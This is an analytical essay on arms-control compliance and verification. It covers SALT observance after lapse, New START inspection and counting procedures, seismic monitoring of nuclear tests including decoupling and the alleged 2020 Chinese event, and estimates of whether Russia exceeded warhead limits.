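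If Chayes and Chayes are right that states tend to comply with treaties, restraint should weaken gradually after a treaty lapses. The legal obligation ends on a set date, but the planning assumptions and office routines may last for years. They concede that nobody can verify how well states comply in general, and they offer the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption. They attribute most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or the time that change takes. Downs and colleagues reply with the Washington Naval Treaty, under which the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced. Ambiguous wording contributed to some disputes under that treaty, but it does not explain these differences in size.

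Coe and Vaynman's model addresses how a state learns what its rival is doing, which these two theories mostly leave out. Two states can save the cost of an arms race by agreeing on a limit, but monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much about the monitored state's forces that the other side would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement. More intrusive inspections make cheating easier to detect but also make exploitation easier, so for some weapons no level of inspection meets both requirements.

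This gives three possible outcomes. If a state's own satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, the two sides can agree on a limit without inspections. If they cannot, but inspections would reveal little else of value, the sides can agree on a limit with inspections. Otherwise they will not agree. Between the world wars the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but reached no agreement on air or land forces. Britain opposed the inspections such an agreement would have needed, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. Coe and Vaynman also argue that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded a few years after a proposed freeze on long-range weapons failed in 1964.

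Parties can sometimes redesign inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized it could not accept the same access to its own factories. The INF Treaty instead provided for intrusive inspections at a narrower set of sites. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

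If a state ends a treaty's inspections but tries to keep its limits in place, Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that this can work only for limits the other side can check on its own. Launchers are large and slow to build, so limits on them should last longer than limits on the warheads inside missiles. Better satellites do not necessarily solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, so it may not make agreements easier to reach.

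The theory has trouble accounting for domestic opponents, whom other scholars regard as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that these opponents are persuasive only because adequate inspections would be dangerous. That may be true of many American debates, but it does not fit the treaty that Washington's hawks attacked most fiercely in the 1980s, which had no on-site inspections.

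### The test of SALT

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two sets of limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, and the two countries observed both even when not legally bound to. The first was the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, a temporary freeze on missile launchers. It lapsed in 1977 while the two governments were still negotiating its successor, but they continued to observe it.

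Keeping the limits after the agreement lapsed in 1977 was not hard. According to Downs and colleagues, the agreement froze land-based launchers at existing levels when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building. It also left room for more submarine missiles and for most improvements in quality. Both governments wanted the next agreement, so it is unclear from the 1977 lapse whether they kept the limit because it matched their plans or because they were protecting the talks.

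SALT II, signed in 1979, is more informative because its limits began to affect both sides. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the overall ceiling for each side as 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, later falling to 2,250. No more than 1,320 of these could be multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Within that limit, each side could have no more than 1,200 multiple-warhead ballistic missiles, of which no more than 820 could be land-based. Each side could also introduce only one new type of land-based missile.

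President Carter asked the Senate to stop considering SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In 1980 he said that the United States would comply with the treaty if the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made a similar statement, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" and made clear on taking office that he would not ratify it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy*. His refusal ended the United States' duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Even so, Reagan announced in 1982 that the United States would not undercut either SALT agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

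Reagan later explained why he had kept to the SALT limits in a statement of 27 May 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986). Talks on deep reductions were about to begin in 1982, and he had wanted a climate of mutual restraint to help them succeed. His stated reason was therefore to keep a later agreement possible, and the timing supports it. American allies mattered too. When he renewed the policy in June 1985, the decision was expected to please NATO governments and upset conservatives at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT*.

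#### What the limits cost

Reagan's statement of May 1986 also gives figures on how far the limits restrained the Soviet Union. In 1979 it had about 750 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, under a sublimit of 1,200. About 600 of these were land-based, under a sublimit of 820. The Soviet Union clearly had the means to build more. By 1986 it was within a few launchers of both sublimits, and its ballistic missile warheads had risen from about 7,000 to over 9,000, which was possible because SALT II limited launchers but not total warheads.

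The Soviet Union may have stopped just below those sublimits because they constrained it, or because its negotiators had obtained limits that fitted its plans. Downs and colleagues favour the second explanation, quoting the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat on the "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty and both countries' projected programmes. The overall ceiling is better evidence, because the Soviet Union would have had to scrap weapons to meet it, and it never made the cut to 2,250. Soviet lawyers could fairly say that the schedule for reductions had never taken effect, since the treaty had not. Even so, the Soviet Union kept the limits that left it room to grow but did not make the reduction that required scrapping weapons, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

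The United States scrapped weapons to stay within the limits. Each new Trident submarine added 24 multiple-warhead missiles to the American count, and dismantling an older Poseidon submarine removed 16. As another Trident entered service in 1985, Reagan had the Poseidon submarine *Sam Rayburn* dismantled. In May 1986, when the eighth Trident was about to start sea trials, he ordered two more Poseidons retired.

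Reagan's explanations differ on how much he gave up by observing the limit. In 1985 he described dismantling the *Sam Rayburn* as going "the extra mile" for arms control. A year later, he said the navy had long planned to retire the other two submarines when their reactor fuel ran out, and that he would have kept them if refuelling had been worth the money. He had reason to emphasize the sacrifice in 1985 and to play it down in 1986, when he was abandoning the policy. The later explanation is easier to check against navy plans and budgets, and it suggests that the United States gave up little that year by observing the limit.

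There are also signs of the bureaucratic habit that Chayes and Chayes describe. Reagan said in the same statement that American military planning would take time to "move out from under the shadow of previous assumptions". In December 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* had criticized the United States for obeying the agreement as if it were law.

#### The disputes and the 131st bomber

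The United States mainly accused the Soviet Union of breaking SALT II's rules on new missile types and encrypted telemetry. The Soviet Union had already used its one permitted new type when it deployed another land-based missile, the SS-25. It said the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13, which the treaty would have allowed. It also encrypted almost all the telemetry from its missile tests. The treaty prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification, so the two sides could argue over how much was allowed. The United States also accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit on the total number of missiles and bombers.

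Chayes and Chayes regard nearly all the alleged Soviet violations of arms agreements in this period as open to honest dispute. The Reagan administration did not, and declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviet Union had broken its political commitment to observe SALT II. Still, the United States kept to the limits for more than two years after first making the charge. In the repeated game, a state responds as soon as it detects an excess, but the American response was slow and small.

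On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. Because it was retiring the two Poseidon submarines, it would remain in "technical" observance for some months. That would end when the air force equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, which would bring the combined total of these bombers and American multiple-warhead missiles above the limit of 1,320.

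The military case for crossing the limit was weak. In the secret *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Poindexter told Reagan that delaying the bomber until late in the year would bring no significant military penalty, though it might make production somewhat less efficient. He also warned that passing the limit just before the November elections would turn a technical matter into a partisan one. The administration considered removing other weapons to compensate for the bomber, but Reagan decided against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Break SALT II Limit on Friday*. The bomber landed for duty in Texas on 28 November, more than three weeks after the elections.

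Reagan had no plans for a large build-up either. He promised in May that, if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. American officials repeated this in July at a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, the body that dealt with SALT disputes. They also invited the Soviet Union to join a new framework of restraint, but it responded negatively, as the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records. The United States had thus replaced the treaty's ceilings with a promise not to exceed Soviet numbers. This is consistent with the United States still fearing a matching build-up but no longer believing that observing SALT II would help it get a better treaty. Reagan gave Soviet violations as his main reason. The evidence does not clearly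 separate that reason from the loss of belief in a better treaty, because he treated the violations as a sign that Moscow was not serious about agreements.

The two sides checked the SALT limits with their own satellites and radars, so objections to inspections played no part. When SALT I lapsed and SALT II went unratified, neither side lost any inspectors, and each could still detect violations about as quickly as before, except where encrypted telemetry interfered. This made it easier to keep the limits without being bound by them, so SALT provides little evidence about whether a warhead limit can survive the end of inspections.

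The Reagan administration's treatment of SALT II and the ABM Treaty offers some evidence on whether legal status matters, because it accused the Soviet Union of breaking both. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and later admitted that it was a violation. This was a much clearer breach than the SS-25, a missile that the administration said violated SALT II. Yet the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty, which it had ratified, while abandoning the limits of the unratified SALT II.

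Chayes and Chayes say that even for the sake of his missile defence programme, Reagan preferred reinterpreting the ABM Treaty to leaving it openly, because leaving would have done him more political harm at home. The contrast with SALT II is partly due to other causes. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, and the ABM Treaty still protected the United States against a Soviet missile defence. But if legal status had made no difference, we would expect the treaty with the clearer violation to have been in more danger. States can probably keep a limit without a legal duty, as the repeated-game condition implies, but the duty probably still adds something.

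## Checking conduct with and without the other side's cooperation

The superpowers could keep to the SALT ceilings without a treaty in force partly because SALT limited launchers, which satellites were enough to check. New START also limited the warheads on deployed missiles, which satellites cannot count, so the two countries had to tell each other the numbers and open their bases to inspectors. An assessor therefore needs to know which evidence depends on the other side's help and what remains when that help stops.

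### Satellites, radar and telemetry

Analysts can count most launchers from space with small errors. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that can't be moved, and digging one takes long enough for satellites to photograph the work many times. A ballistic missile submarine has a fixed number of launch tubes and returns to one of a few known ports. Heavy bombers need long runways and mostly park in the open. Truck-mounted launchers are harder to count because they leave their bases or sit in garages, so analysts may have to count garages and guess how many are full.

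A shroud covers the warheads at the top of a missile, so a missile carrying one warhead looks the same from outside as one of the same type carrying six, however sharp the satellite image. If images show 400 loaded missiles, the total could be 1,200 warheads at three per missile or 1,600 at four, and only the second total is above the New START ceiling.

New START also made it easier to count missiles from space. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal missiles from them. That promise lapsed with the treaty, so a state that hides new missiles no longer breaks it.

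Radar and telemetry collection are useful mainly when a state tests a missile. Radars can follow the missile in flight and track the objects it releases. Radio receivers can pick up its telemetry, which engineers use to work out how the engines performed and how much weight the missile can lift. These observations suggest the largest number of warheads a type of missile can carry, and so how much room there is for upload, but they do not show how many warheads are on the missiles in the silos.

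Radar can still track missile tests after cooperation ends, but the other side can't read the telemetry if the testing state encrypts it. New START's telemetry exchange covered at most five launches a year.

### Following missiles between declarations

According to the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, each side declared twice a year its total of deployed warheads, separate totals for land-based missiles and submarines, and a figure for each base open to inspection. An analyst could therefore check whether the base figures were consistent with the total.

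Notifications kept these figures up to date. Every missile had a unique identifier, so an analyst reading a notification knew exactly which missile had moved or changed status. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required each side to mark the identifier on the missile's first stage, repeat it on the launch canister or container, and never change it.

Suppose a September declaration lists 40 deployed missiles with 120 warheads at a base. In October, a notification reports that a particular missile has moved from its silo to a storage building. If an inspection list had shown three warheads on that missile, the analyst's estimate falls to 117. In November, a different missile goes into the empty silo. The analyst knows which missile it is but not how many warheads it carries. If missiles of this type can carry up to six, the base now has between 118 and 123 warheads. The next declaration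 would give a new total.

A submarine can change the total much more. If one carrying 16 missiles with four warheads each unloads for long-term maintenance, the deployed total falls by 64, then rises again when the crew reloads the missiles. A state near the ceiling could go over it for a few weeks simply because two submarines returned to service before a third had left. Without notifications, the other side might see a submarine in dry dock but would have to guess when its missiles came off and how many warheads they had carried.

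Identifying numbers on missiles also made it harder to hide extra ones. If inspectors found a missile whose number was missing from the database, they had evidence of a violation without having to count anything else. Notifications, however, depended entirely on the other side's honesty. A state that wanted to load extra warheads in secret would not announce it, so the treaty combined notifications with inspections.

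### A Type One inspection

Type One inspections were the visits to bases with deployed weapons. For a missile in a silo, the annex and the annual report describe the following procedure:

1. The inspectors fly to an agreed airport and name the base they want to visit within four hours of landing.
2. Within an hour, the base has to freeze. It may not move missiles out, open closed silo doors, or start adding or removing reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.
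3. The hosts declare how many reentry vehicles are on each deployed missile at the base.
4. The inspectors choose one missile, and the freeze ends for the others.
5. At the silo, the inspectors use a satellite receiver to compare its coordinates with those in the database. They may watch the door open and keep the top of the silo in view while the hosts prepare the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, or take it out.
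6. The hosts may cover the reentry vehicles out of the inspectors' sight. If they do this in a closed room, the inspectors may first search it for spare reentry vehicles and then guard or seal the exits.
7. Each inspector may look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away, and counts the covered reentry vehicles. The count should match the number declared for that missile.

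The order matters because the hosts have to declare how many warheads each missile carries before they know which missile the inspectors will choose. By then the freeze has begun, so they cannot remove a warhead to make the missile match a false figure.

The front section may also hold objects that the hosts say are not nuclear weapons. The hosts have to demonstrate this, and they may do so with a neutron detector, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. The hosts take two background readings at least 50 metres away, and the inspectors may watch. If the average of the two readings is B counts, the object passes when its own reading is no higher than

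B + 4√B.

With a background of 100 counts, the limit is 140. Such random counts usually vary by about the square root of their average, here about 10, so a harmless object would rarely fail by chance. The test gives a result without revealing anything about a warhead's design.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that inspectors under the older START treaty checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type. New START inspectors could count the warheads a missile actually carried, but on at most ten missiles a year, so how much they learned about the rest depended on how widespread any cheating was.

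If a state secretly adds a warhead to one missile in ten and inspectors pick ten missiles at random each year, the chance that they pick at least one overloaded missile in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the state has overloaded only one missile in fifty, the chance is about 18 percent in a year and 64 percent over five years. In a force of 500 missiles, the first case would mean 50 extra warheads and the second 10.

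Inspections are therefore much better at catching a large excess than a small one. They may still discourage small excesses, because one wrong count would show that the state's declaration was false. Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon in the New START negotiations, told senators that inspections would help deter cheating in this way, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

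The State Department acknowledged that restoring the full system of inspections, data and notifications would still have left some uncertainty about how many warheads Russia had deployed in 2024.

### How an estimate ages

After a state stops sending data, its last declaration remains useful for a while. Crews need time and equipment to load warheads, which limits how much the actual number deployed can have changed since then.

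A hypothetical base last declared 50 missiles with three warheads each, 150 in all, though each missile could carry six. If crews can refit five missiles with six warheads every three months, and started on the day the data stopped, the base could have up to 210 warheads after one year and 300 after two and a half years, when every missile would be full. The state may have added none, but an analyst can no longer show this from the declaration.

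The analyst can narrow the range with other evidence. Heavy traffic between a warhead storage site and the silos would be suspicious, and its absence would be somewhat reassuring. But a service truck at a silo may have brought either warheads or a replacement part. An old declaration can therefore support a confident judgement that no large build-up has occurred, but it cannot rule out a small excess. American officials reached much the same judgement about Russia's deployed warheads.

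The uncertainty affects planning even if the actual number has not changed. A cautious military planner prepares for something near the top of the range, so once the range widens to 150 to 300, the planner may ask for forces to match 300. The Arms Control Association has argued that verification helps by reducing such worst-case estimates.

Independent researchers face the same difficulty with less information. They count launchers on commercial satellite images, read official statements and budgets, and multiply the launchers by an assumed number of warheads on each. The Federation of American Scientists publishes estimates of this kind. Even if researchers count silos accurately, their total will be 300 too high if they assume four warheads on each of 300 missiles and the real average is three. While New START was working, they could compare their totals with the official ones governments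 published. Without official totals, researchers may reach similar estimates because they share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Open-source analysis is most useful when the limit concerns something large and visible. Anyone can buy a satellite image to check a claim about a new silo field, but the public must largely trust a government's statement about secret intelligence.

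### The test ban and the moratoria

A ban on nuclear tests is harder to check than a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, even though the ban sets the limit at zero. A small enough explosion leaves almost nothing for distant instruments to record.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not, according to a February statement by the CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The ninth, Russia, revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on an equal footing with the United States, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from the German research institute SWP.

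Russia's decision made entry into force less likely but did not remove any inspection rights, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. For now, national moratoria are the main restraint on testing. SWP notes that the American moratorium, which dates from 1992, still lets the United States resume testing if another state tests. The United States can therefore also use an accusation of secret testing to justify ending its moratorium. President Trump justified his testing order of October 2025 by citing Russian and Chinese tests, although his energy secretary soon played the order down.

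The treaty sets no minimum yield (the energy an explosion releases) for the explosions it bans. The United States takes the ban to cover any experiment in which the nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, and a statement by a group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) asserted that all the signatories share this zero-yield reading. Subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives squeeze plutonium but the chain reaction dies out, are allowed. The United States has carried out 34 of them in Nevada since 1992, by SWP's count. In a supercritical experiment the reaction grows, so it counts as a forbidden explosion however little damage it would do.

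*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) reports that a typical subcritical test releases nuclear energy equal to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, and that a test is unambiguously supercritical above a few tens of grams. The CTBTO puts its network's threshold for identifying a test at about 500 tonnes, roughly ten million times that supercritical level. The chemical explosives used in such an experiment can also release far more energy than a few grams of nuclear yield, so a permitted experiment and a forbidden one would shake the ground almost equally.

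### From magnitude to yield

The CTBTO's network will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 are operating. The network detects waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and it samples the air for radioactive material. Seismic stations are the most sensitive for detecting underground tests.

Seismologists commonly describe the size of such a test by its body-wave magnitude, written m_b. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit more means waves ten times as large. A standard formula, fitted to explosions at the Soviet test site at Shagan in Kazakhstan, is

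m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. For 1 kiloton the logarithm is 0 and the magnitude is 4.45. Ten tons is 0.01 kilotons, whose logarithm is −2, so the magnitude is 4.45 − 1.5 = 2.95.

The numbers depend on the rock. *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions* (2009) gives another formula, for granite in the Sahara and Nevada, in which 4.45 becomes 3.93 and 0.75 becomes 0.89:

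| Yield | Shagan formula | Granite formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.93 |
| 500 tons | 4.22 | 3.66 |
| 10 tons | 2.95 | 2.15 |

The choice of formula can greatly change the estimated yield. For one Indian test in 1998, the Shagan formula gave 12 kilotons, while the 2009 paper argued from the granite data for about 60. All such formulas give only rough estimates for explosions of a few tons, because researchers derived them mostly from much larger ones.

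Magnitude alone also doesn't show whether an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive gas escaping from the ground can, but a deep or well-sealed test may release no detectable gas. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) points out that a government could then say it had set off ordinary explosives. Blaming mining would be less convincing, because mines usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence that seismologists can recognize.

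### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

When a bomb goes off tightly packed in rock, it crushes and cracks the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a technique called decoupling, the bomb hangs in the middle of a large cavity, so the hot gas spreads out before it pushes on the walls. The pressure on the walls may then be low enough for the rock to spring back without breaking, which makes the waves much weaker.

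Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that hiding a 1-kiloton explosion requires a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. Digging a spherical cavity of that size would mean removing about 33,500 cubic metres of rock, and a satellite might see where it is dumped.

The best decoupling on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock the factor is closer to 20 to 40, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, summarized in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). Kitov gives only 5 to 10 for a tunnel. A factor of 40 makes a 1-kiloton explosion look like a 25-ton one and lowers the magnitude given by the Shagan formula from 4.45 to 3.25. But the testers cannot be sure of the factor beforehand, and if they overestimate it, the network may identify the test.

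Explosions below the 500-tonne threshold may be detectable at known test sites, because seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, who thought this might reveal explosions of a few tons or less. A muffled test at an old site may therefore be easier to detect than a test that produces a somewhat larger signal at a place with no earlier recordings.

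### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to conceal it. He also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, and its April 2025 compliance report did not mention Chinese tests, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

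The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. China's embassy in Washington said the country was keeping its moratorium, KRDO reported.

JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, compares two statements by Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO. On 6 February he said that the organisation's monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February he said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below its 500-tonne threshold, and that this data alone was not enough to determine their cause with confidence. The statements are compatible because the network recorded the events but could not identify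 what caused them.

Also on 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave the magnitude as 2.75 and said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. For that magnitude, the two formulas give about 5 tons with the Shagan values and about 47 tons with the granite values. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also estimated perhaps tens of tons, but said that a cavity could have hidden hundreds of tons or even a kiloton, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for Chinese tests at the Lop Nur site between 1990 and 1996, so the waves in 2020 were less than a hundredth the size of those from the weakest of these tests.

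NORSAR did find some support for the American claim. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and mainly produces compressional waves, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves. The compressional waves in this signal were strong. But NORSAR had good data from only one station, and a natural earthquake can look like an explosion from a single direction. "We can't really confirm or deny whether a nuclear test took place," Dando told NPR (2026).

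SWP is more confident than the seismologists. It describes the two events as explosions beneath the Lop Nur test site and suggests that the second was the cavity collapsing after the first. It multiplies a State Department estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, and concludes that the resulting 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion.

This argument has two problems. JIIA points out that the coordinates Floyd published lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site, and they work out to be about 60 kilometres from each other. A cavity would collapse where the bomb went off. Locations for such weak events may be wrong by tens of kilometres, so a collapse is still possible, but the description of the site is too confident. The yield calculation is also circular. It assumes that China muffled the explosion, and the larger yield this implies is then used as evidence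 that the explosion was nuclear. Without that assumption, 10 tons of ordinary explosives would fit equally well.

Satellite images did not settle the allegation that China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. SWP cites analyses showing new roads, tunnels and explosives stores there between 2020 and 2024, but similar work was visible at the American and Russian test sites. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing in the images that supported or disproved the allegation.

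The published evidence therefore leaves open whether the event was an earthquake, a chemical explosion or a small nuclear test. The United States may be keeping better evidence secret. Chinese and American officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss the allegation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### The accusations against Russia

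Washington has accused Russia for longer and published less evidence. In its report covering 2018, the State Department said Russia had "probably" conducted weapons-related tests at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya since 1995. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, a later report said Russia had failed to keep to the zero-yield standard, but that the United States did not know "how many, if any" supercritical tests Russia had carried out. The report covering 2020 said outright that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield", according to the association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. DiNanno repeated the charge in February 2026.

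The charges against Russia became firmer over the years, but outsiders had no magnitude, date or location to examine, unlike in the Chinese case. Russia's mission in Vienna replied that the accusations against both countries lacked evidence, according to NEWS.ru's *Россия отвергла претензии США по ядерным испытаниям*. If the yields were tiny, seismic stations could not have settled the argument, so the lack of detections does not clear Russia.

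The military value of a hidden test depends on its yield. According to the National Academies report, tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help improve some weapon designs. An experiment just above the critical point would have far fewer uses. The evidence is therefore weakest for the violations that would gain a state least.

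### What access could add

Better instruments can lower the detection threshold. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in 2026 to learn how to recognize decoupled tests. But even the distant stations need some help from governments. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, refers to an American report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from seismic stations on its territory.

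Inspectors at the site could look for radioactive gas, tunnels and disturbed ground. The CTBTO practises for this. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The CTBTO has no right to carry out a real inspection until the treaty enters into force, but governments can offer access voluntarily before then. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

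Even close access has limits when the nuclear yield is near zero. A nuclear explosion produces neutrinos, particles that pass through rock and that a state cannot block. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) calculates that a 10-ton detector about 20 metres away could show that a 10-ton explosion was not entirely nuclear. Showing that no more than 1 percent of the yield, or 100 kilograms, was nuclear would take a detector weighing a few thousand tons, about 10 metres away. Verifying a threshold of 1 kilogram is impractical, and the line between subcritical and supercritical tests lies far below that.

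Gamma-ray measurements may work better. The 2026 paper on gamma spectroscopy uses machine learning to estimate yields between 1 gram and 100 kilograms, which includes the few tens of grams above which a test is clearly supercritical. But inspectors could use the method on a real experiment only if the testing state let them take the necessary measurements.

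## Judging the evidence: the New START limits from 2023 to 2026

Anyone judging adherence to the New START limits has an agreed figure to start from, unlike anyone judging the accusations of secret nuclear tests. Russia and the United States each declared their forces under the treaty's counting rules until the exchange broke down in early 2023. An assessor can work out how far the real numbers could have moved since those declarations and compare the result with what governments and independent researchers have published.

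### The last declarations

Russia's last declaration described its forces as of 1 September 2022. The American totals, published in May 2023, are for 1 March of that year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024).

| Central limit | Ceiling | Russia, September 2022 | United States, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,419 |
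| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 540 | 662 |
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Russia was one warhead below the warhead limit, while the United States was 131 below it. The United States was exactly at the limit of 800 launchers, and Russia was 41 below it. A very small increase could therefore have put Russia over the warhead limit or the United States over the launcher limit.

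Russia's figure of 1,549 is one warhead below the ceiling, although its missiles have room for many more, so Russia probably loaded them with the ceiling in mind. Its newer submarines carry the Bulava missile, which has room for six warheads, and analysts believe that its main land-based missile, the Yars, holds four. If every missile were full, the force Russia had in early 2026 would carry more than 2,000 warheads.

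In February 2023 Russia promised to keep all three limits but ended data exchanges, notifications and inspections. Ending them mainly made the warhead limit harder to check.

### What the State Department found

When the US Senate approved New START, it required the administration to certify every January that Russia was complying or explain in detail why it could not certify this. Because certification needs positive evidence, a refusal to certify may mean that Russia broke a rule or only that nobody could tell whether it had.

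The findings for 2022 and 2023 were that Russia had refused inspections and commission meetings and, after the suspension, had withheld data and notifications. For 2024, the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* listed five duties that Russia had broken: inspections, commission meetings, notifications, data updates and talks on telemetry.

The department handled the warhead limit differently. It did not find that Russia had exceeded 1,550. It said that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2024, and called this a "serious compliance concern". Its judgement has three parts, each with its own level of confidence:

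- Russia did not go above the limits on a large scale ("high confidence").
- Russia was close to the warhead limit for much of the year ("probably").
- Russia exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year ("may have").

The department did not list the other two limits among its concerns, nor did it find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security. A newspaper could accurately report that Washington refused to certify Russian compliance, but readers would easily take this to mean that it had caught Russia with too many warheads.

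In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep the limits but declined to discuss American concerns. The refusal is weak evidence either way, because a government slightly over the limit would avoid the subject, and so would one under the limit that did not want to reopen the argument about inspections. The details behind the American judgement are in a classified annex, so outsiders have to take the "high confidence" largely on trust.

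Researchers still use the finding for 2024. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as the official view of the warhead limit, although the paper's own estimate describes Russian forces in March 2026.

### Why nobody could rule out a small excess

The State Department gave two reasons for its uncertainty, Russia's closeness to the limit and the missing data. A simple calculation shows how they combine. Suppose American analysts can estimate Russia's deployed warheads with a typical error of 50. (This is only an illustration, since the US government does not publish its margin of error.) If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true number is above the limit is

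1 − Φ((1,550 − estimate) / error),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. With an estimate of 1,549 the fraction is 1/50, or 0.02, and the chance is about 49 percent. Other estimates and errors give very different answers:

| Best estimate | Typical error | Chance of being above 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,549 | 50 | 49% |
| 1,549 | 5 | 42% |
| 1,500 | 50 | 16% |
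| 1,419 | 50 | 0.4% |

Ten times better intelligence would barely help an assessor judge whether Russia was within the limit, but the judgment would be much easier if Russia stayed 50 warheads below it. The last row uses the American total for March 2023, which was so far below the limit that an observer who knew as little about American warheads as Washington knew about Russian ones could still have been almost sure the United States was complying. A state can therefore make an unverified promise more believable by staying far below the limit.

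The same typical error of 50 makes a large excess easy to detect. If Russia had been 300 warheads over the limit, an estimate of 1,549 would have been too low by six times the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that is about one in a billion.

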